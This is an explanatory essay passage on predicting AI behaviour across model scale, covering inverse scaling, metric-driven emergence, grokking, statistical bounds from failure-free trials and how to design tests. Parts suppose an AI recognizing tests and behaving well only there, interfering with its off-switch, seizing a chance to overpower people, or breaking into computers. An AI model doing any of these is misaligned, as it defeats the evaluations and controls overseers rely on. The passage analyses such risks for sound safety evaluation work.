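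Trends can also reverse more than once. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues organized, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse. When Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same tasks, performance still declined with size on only four. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose someone wins a bet that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, for an expected value of −$89. A very weak model guesses. A somewhat better one judges the bet by its outcome and wrongly answers that it was right to take, and a model that can work out the expected value answers correctly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the earlier decline in accuracy on this task.

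More recent reversals include the coherence scores of the GPT-5.4 family and OLMo-3's rate of instrumental responses, which rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. Researchers who had stopped at OLMo-3's peak might have predicted that the rate would keep rising.

Some sudden changes are products of the measure. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined 29 metrics and found that apparent jumps in ability disappeared under metrics that treated small models more fairly. For example, suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit is independent of the others:

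| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column gives much earlier warning than the second, but some harms depend on the second. An AI that has to complete ten steps to break into a computer gains nothing from completing nine, so the sudden rise in successful break-ins would be real even if the underlying skill had improved steadily. People get the early warning only if they know which steps to measure.

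Other sudden changes are harder to attribute to a harsh metric. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a small network that learned modular division, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. It mastered its training examples early, but its accuracy on new ones rose from almost nothing to almost perfect only much later. In such experiments, a network can master its training examples in about 1,000 steps but take 100,000 or more to do well on new ones. Anyone who tested the network on new examples at step 50,000 would have seen little sign of the coming rise.

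Theory can help by identifying what to measure. Steinhardt's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of uranium and graphite. The reactor could not sustain a chain reaction until the team added the 57th layer. Fermi had predicted when this would happen from nuclear theory and measurements, and had control rods ready.

If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below 1, a steady supply of neutrons is multiplied by 1 / (1 − k). This is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so the neutron count rises steeply as k approaches 1. Its reciprocal falls smoothly to zero, so physicists can extrapolate it to predict when the reaction will sustain itself. Steinhardt notes that AI researchers have no equivalent of Fermi's theory or his measurements, though he thinks they could develop both.

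### What a run of successes establishes

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make it less than 5% likely. After n trials without a failure, the bound is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

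If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. That may be good enough for a model that is rarely used, but at that rate it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Bounding the rate at one in a million with the same confidence requires about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester runs each of 20 scenarios 50 times, and the model either always or never fails in a given scenario. The thousand runs then contain only 20 independent results, and the bound is about 14%. Running the same scenarios another thousand times would not lower it.

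Yudkowsky points out that a statistical guarantee no longer holds when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. If the model recognizes 900 of the 1,000 trials as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 100 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to about 3%. Even those 100 provide no evidence about situations the tester can't reproduce, such as a real opportunity to overpower everyone.

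The bound also doesn't apply to the next model unless we assume a limit on how much the failure rate can change. If the rate can at most double from one model to the next, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.6% for the next model and 2.4% three models later. If it can increase tenfold each time, the bound three models later is above 100% and therefore useless.

Evidence for such an assumption is hard to collect because there are few models in any series. Suppose researchers have tested six successive models and the failure rate never more than doubled from one to the next. By the same formula, with only five changes observed, up to 45% of changes could still more than double the failure rate, even if past and future changes follow the same pattern. A million more trials on each model would only measure those five changes more precisely.

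### Testing a claim of invariance

How much a test on weak systems can show depends on the kind of claim. A single exception refutes a claim that a property holds at every level of capability, so inexpensive tests on small models can be very informative. If the claim is that a behaviour appears only above some threshold of capability, supporters and critics both expect small models not to show it, so its absence there doesn't help decide between them. If the claim sets a bound that varies with capability, tests can check the bound at every level they reach. If the claim is that a property holds only in the limit, no finite series of results could count against the claim.

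Suppose a training method is supposed to stop agents from interfering with their off-switch, however capable they are. A good test would begin with a prediction, such as an interference rate below 1% at every level of capability. Researchers would then train agents of at least five sizes, including very weak ones, with the same data and method. They would train each size several times, since one run could be unusual. Comparing models from different companies would be much less informative, because any difference in behaviour could come from their training rather than their capability.

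The researchers would also have to check that each agent understood the switch and had something to gain by disabling it. If an agent leaves the switch alone because it never noticed the switch, its behavior is not evidence that the method works. They could also vary whether disabling the switch is useful, as in the experiment on workplace shortcuts.

The best test of whether results carry over is to predict them for the largest agent before training it. If small agents interfered in 0.2% of trials and the largest did so in 5%, the claim that results carry over would have failed. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as failure, or they could explain the result away by saying that the largest agent had not really learned the method. Several correct predictions in a row would be better evidence of a smooth trend than a curve fitted afterwards to all the results.

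Failing to find a difference between agents of two sizes isn't enough to show that they behave alike. If each agent shows some behaviour in about half of 100 trials, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 trials per agent.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the book's case for not being open to this kind of test. Soares had anticipated the charge in 2022. He said he would learn little from an AI's success at answering moral questions, and admitted that people had already seen most of the early warning evidence he expected. He could imagine changing his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he described these as levels he hoped to recognize when he saw them. That makes his prediction hard to test before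 the event, though it could still be true.

Researchers who want to compare behaviour across levels also need a measure of capability that works at the highest levels. The evaluation organization METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the system can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two systems with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might therefore receive similar scores, and researchers could mistake a large change in behaviour between them for random variation between equally capable systems.
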